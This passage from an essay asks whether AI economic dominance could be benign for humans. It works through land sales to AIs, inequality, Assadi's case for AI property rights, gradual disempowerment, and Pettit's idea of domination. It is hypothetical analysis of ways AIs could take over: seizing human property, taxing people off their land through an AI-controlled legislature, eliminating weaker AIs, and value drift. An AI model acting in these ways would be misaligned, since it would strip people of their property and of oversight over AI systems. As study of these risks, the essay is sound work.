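| What "benign" might mean | How it can fail lawfully |
|---|---|
| No one is worse off than before | AIs sell cheaper designs, and human designers lose their customers |
| The division of the gains is just | An AI with no rival bidders pays $11 million a year for a site worth $1,010 million to it |
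| The gains are secure | A legislature passes a tax that people cannot afford to pay |
| Humans still govern themselves | A council hands its decisions to an AI adviser until nobody in the town can judge the advice |

Even if every deal is lawful, the law may allow unfair prices or ruinous competition. The law can also change, and whoever dominates the economy may have a large say in how. Consent adds some protection, but only for the people who are asked. For example, designers who lose customers to an AI are not parties to its sales, so nobody needs their consent.

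The four meanings are also largely independent. Barnett's rich minority might be better off than anyone is today but have no influence. A poor community might govern itself and have secure property but be much worse off than before AI.

### A hundred sales

Trades that each benefit both parties can together leave people worse off if the trades have side effects. Suppose that 100 towns can each gain 1 by selling land to an AI, but each sale costs every other town 0.02, perhaps because the AI builds a data centre on the site and slightly raises everyone's electricity bills. If all 100 towns sell, each gains 1 from its own sale and loses 1.98 from the other 99.

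| Towns that sell | Result for a town that sells | Result for a town that refuses | Total for all 100 towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | −0.02 | −0.98 |
| 50 | +0.02 | −1.00 | −49 |
| 100 | −0.98 | – | −98 |

Each town gains 1 by selling, whatever the other towns do, so they all sell. Each then loses 1.98 from the other 99 sales, which leaves it 0.98 worse off than if nobody had sold. Every sale is lawful and consensual, and every seller is right to think that refusing would leave it worse off.

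The non-worseness claim excludes these sales by its own terms, since each of them costs the other towns 1.98 in total.

Higher bills leave the towns 0.98 worse off, whether or not this counts as a harm in the relevant sense. A defender could answer that it does not, because nobody has a right to cheap electricity. A baker does not wrong her neighbours by buying flour, even if this raises its price a little. That is a reasonable view of what counts as a wrong, and the non-worseness claim would then cover the sales again. But this would not rescue the argument for benign dominance, which needs a conclusion about how well people do.

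The effect on humans as a whole depends on who receives the extra money that the towns pay for electricity. If people own the power stations, some humans gain what others lose, and humans as a whole may be better off. If AIs own them, the extra money goes to AIs instead. Mutually beneficial trades are therefore more likely to leave humans better off overall while people own the things that AIs compete for, and this becomes less likely as people sell them.

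Side effects can also be good. If every sale benefited each of the other towns by 0.02, perhaps because the AI used the sites to develop medicines, each town would end up 2.98 better off. So adding up the gains of the people who trade isn't enough to tell whether trade with AIs would make people richer or poorer, and the example doesn't show that it would make them poorer.

Even if the side effects are bad, the towns may be able to profit from selling. Suppose the AI gains 5 from each site. A government could charge it 1.98 per sale and share the money among the other 99 towns. The AI would still gain 3.02 from each site, so it would keep buying, and every town would end up 1 better off. But this requires a government with authority over all 100 towns and the AI. A town acting alone could only refuse to sell, and would then lose 1.98 instead of 0.98.

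### Who gets the human share

Even if average human income rose to ten times today's level, many people could still be poor. If the richest 1% received 95% of all human income, the other 99% would average about half of today's average income.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would probably lead to ever-increasing inequality among humans. When wages no longer matter, income depends on what people own, and the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors would end up with nearly everything. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, add that people with little savings when AI takes their jobs might be unable to support themselves. Both problems could arise even if AIs owned nothing and every firm using them paid competitive prices. Redistribution could solve both, as it could for sweatshop workers,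 if a state were still able and willing to carry it out.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form, the A-corp, for companies built around AI agents, and considers the objection that A-corps would speed up the loss of human power. Part of its answer is that the returns from automating human labour will flow somewhere in any case. This is true, and a good reason not to blame one legal form for all the effects of automation. But whether the division is just depends on where the returns flow, and property and company law greatly influence that.

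Even if humans divided their 0.1% equally among themselves, it might still be an unfair share for humanity. On Roemer's test, for instance, AIs that owned themselves could be exploiting humans who were ten times richer than people are today, if those humans would do better still with an equal share of the world's assets. Someone who thinks only absolute living standards matter would not object, but that view is also a theory of justice, and the fact that every trade benefited both sides does not support it.

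### Why AIs might respect human property

People who no longer work would depend on AIs continuing to respect their property. The zinc model and Salib and Goldstein's argument rely mainly on people still producing something AIs want. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi tries to show that people would be safe even if they produced nothing and lived entirely off their property.

Assadi, Mechanize's chief of staff, proposes giving AIs the right to own property and earn wages, so that they would have something to lose if property became insecure. If a group of AIs seized everything humans owned, every other AI could be next, and would have less reason to work or invest.

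Assadi's example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would be safe afterwards. Russia after 1917 shows how much damage such insecurity can do. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry and took grain from peasants, and according to Assadi industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The civil war caused part of that collapse, so the figures overstate the effect of the seizures.

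Owning only a tiny share of all property would help protect humans, because AIs would gain little by taking it. If humans owned 0.1%, taking it would make AIs only about 0.1% richer. The AIs would lose overall if the fear this caused reduced the value of their own property by more than that.

But the fear would be small if AIs were confident that only humans were at risk. In episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, the host Daniel Filan suggests to Assadi that AIs could take property only from owners who do no useful work. Assadi answers that AIs that are useful now will become obsolete. An AI that expects better models to replace it, and hopes to live off its savings, would not want a rule that strips owners of their property once they stop being useful.

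Filan points out that this assumes AI keeps improving. The best possible AIs would have no successors to fear. Assadi replies that they might still need the work of weaker AIs, which could go on strike if they felt threatened. Filan answers that the strongest AIs could get rid of the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi suggests that the weaker AIs could destroy those computers first. The safety of human property then depends on how hard it would be to destroy computers in the distant future, which both treat as an open question.

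Filan also asks why people do not spare pigs to set a good example for AIs. Assadi answers that animals cannot understand a trade and do not respect each other's lives or property, whereas people can do both. A man who sells ice cream on a beach understands almost nothing about how Amazon is organised, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. However, he is safe partly because a government that Amazon does not control would punish the theft. AIs that dominated the economy might also run the police and the courts.

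One theft could also lead to others. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of trying to take some human property, and that once one has tried, the others have less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63%. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning but thinks AIs might police each other, since they would all lose from a general collapse of property rights.

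The most serious gap concerns partial losses. Assadi notes that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Thomas Jefferson planned to teach American Indians modern farming so that they would need less land, and then obtain the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Assadi considers this economically rational, though not necessarily just, and superior AIs could find something similar rational.

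AIs might not even have to break the law to get the town's land. Suppose an AI-controlled legislature taxed every site like the town's at $50 million a year. An AI that makes $1,010 million from a site could easily pay this. The town makes only $10 million a year from using the land itself, so it would be better off giving the land away than keeping it. The tax would apply equally to every owner and wouldn't frighten any AI that could afford it. So the fear of setting a precedent does little to protect humans from rules that apply to everyone but that only humans find unbearable.

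Assadi expects AIs to control most property in the future whatever people do. Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at about 5–10% if AIs have property rights and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are personal judgments. In Assadi's view, the biggest danger is a single AI, or a closely coordinated group, that quickly surpasses the rest of the world economy. Such an AI would not need anyone else's labour or investment, so it would have no reason to reassure workers or investors.

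Simon Lermen is much more pessimistic, arguing in *on owning galaxies* (January 2026) that human property rights are unlikely to survive superintelligence. The essay criticises the idea that people will one day exchange their AI shares for whole galaxies. In Lermen's view, humanity's continued existence is already fragile and unusual, so it would be odd to assume that people's shares will survive. A commenter replies that developers will probably give superintelligences the kind of instructions one gives a good remote worker, and that governments could then ask the superintelligences how to keep the world stable.

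If AIs reliably follow such instructions, people are safe because the AIs serve them, and the property argument adds little. Assadi accepts this but expects AIs' values to drift and property rights to become the main protection. People would then rely on AIs' continued interest in rules that AIs could change.

### Rich people with little influence

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which humans keep significant wealth but gradually lose their influence over the economy. They argue that markets and states have served people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because both have depended on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI could weaken this steering and dependence without any AI trying to seize power.

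Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so firms have a strong reason to produce what people want. If people received 0.1% of all income, their spending could direct only about 0.1% of production. They might buy ten times as much as today, but they would have almost no say in whether the rest of the economy built hospitals or covered the countryside in data centres.

States might become less responsive too. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because they live largely on income such as oil revenue. The same could happen to the town. Suppose residents pay the council $50 million a year in taxes. The AI provides 18% of the council's income if the lease is $11 million, and two-thirds if it is $100 million. The higher rent is fairer, but it also gives the council more reason to fear offending the AI than offending the residents. Better terms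 can therefore make people richer while weakening their control over their own government.

This outcome is not inevitable. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. But Norway still needed Norwegians to run its hospitals, pay taxes and serve in its army. A state that could get all of this from AIs would be in a position no state has been in before. For example, police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but AIs that replaced them might not refuse.

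Redistribution would protect people's incomes, but it could make the problem worse. If most people lived on state payments, the state would have economic power over them, and they would have little over it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people would have to rely on politics to protect them just as AI was weakening their political influence.

*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* describes a vicious cycle in which humans could voluntarily hand more and more power to AIs, even if each AI does what its user wants. A mayor who let an AI set the budget might save money, and neighbouring mayors would then feel pressure to do the same. Like the 100 towns, each mayor could make a sensible choice, and together they could reach an outcome that none of them would have chosen.

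Losing influence temporarily is less serious than losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A council that always follows its AI adviser does not meet this definition if it could dismiss the adviser and manage without it. But if nobody in the town still knows how to run the water supply, the council does meet it, even though it keeps the legal right to dismiss the adviser.

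*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that power would become concentrated among humans instead of passing to AIs. Humans who had much more money than AIs would still decide what the economy and the entertainment industry produced. People harmed by AI content would visibly do badly and lose status, while those who chose better would gain it. This is a fair reply if humans own the AIs, but it doesn't help the argument from mutual gain, which is supposed to work even if AIs own nearly everything.

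*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different doubt, that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. A society whose economy and government were failing its people might also lose the ability to build chips and power stations. That could slow disempowerment or give people a chance to reverse it, though such a society would hardly be a benign outcome.

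Kulveit and colleagues support their case with theories of how states developed and examples such as oil states. They don't estimate how likely the outcome is, and they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. Their argument shows that wealth would not guarantee influence, but it is too general to show how quickly influence would disappear.

### Dependence on a kind master

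Some people would happily give up influence in return for wealth and good treatment. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that they would be giving up their freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave does as he likes, but only because the master lets him. The master could change his mind at any time and the slave could do nothing about it, so the slave has good reason to watch the master's moods and avoid annoying him.

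For Pettit, then, domination means having unchecked power over someone, whether or not one uses it. The philosopher Adam Bales defines it more narrowly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that he distinguishes domination, in which AIs actively exercise power over humans, from disenfranchisement, in which AIs play the key role in determining humanity's future. People whom AIs treated well and never interfered with would be disenfranchised but not dominated in Bales's sense, though they would still be dominated in Pettit's sense if the AIs had unchecked power over them.

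Suppose the AI pays the town the generous rent of $600 million a year and has never threatened anyone. Pettit would still say that it dominates the town if it could stop paying or take the land whenever it liked. The residents would be rich and nobody would be forcing the council to do anything, but the council might drop a plan to inspect the site because it doesn't want to seem ungrateful.

Critics such as the philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that power over someone reduces her freedom only if there is some chance that its holder will use it. A human master's kindness may not last, but if developers could build an AI that was certain to remain kind, it would be harder to say what the town lacked. Pettit answers that the residents' choices would still depend on the AI's goodwill and not on their own rights. People who care mainly about how their lives go may not find this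 a serious loss. But nobody can yet guarantee that an AI will remain kind, so even someone who rejects Pettit's theory has reason to want a check on it.

Another objection is that everyone depends on the restraint of others. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that Pettit's kind of freedom is impossible, because enough people could always band together and overpower any check. The other 49 states could overpower Alaska, for example, yet it seems strange to call Alaskans their slaves. Pettit holds that only an actual agent, such as a person or an organised group, can dominate someone, so people who could form such a group but haven't do not yet dominate anybody.

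On Pettit's view, whether AIs dominate people depends partly on the structure of the AI economy. A single AI that owned everything would dominate people, however generous it was. Thousands of competing AIs might not, if people could leave one for another and take any of them to court. But in the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, there might be no master at all, only markets and governments that no longer respond to people. Pettit's theory does not describe that loss very well, because it treats domination as power that someone holds.

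Pettit also thinks that a check on power protects people's freedom only if the people who live under that power share control of the check. If AIs enforced the law against each other, humans might be safe, but they would be relying on the enforcers' goodwill. The shutdown power in the Delaware draft would be a human check, at least where people controlled the company's member. But such a power is worth little to people who cannot afford to use it. A council that received two-thirds of its income from an AI would switch the AI off only if the council were very unhappy with it.
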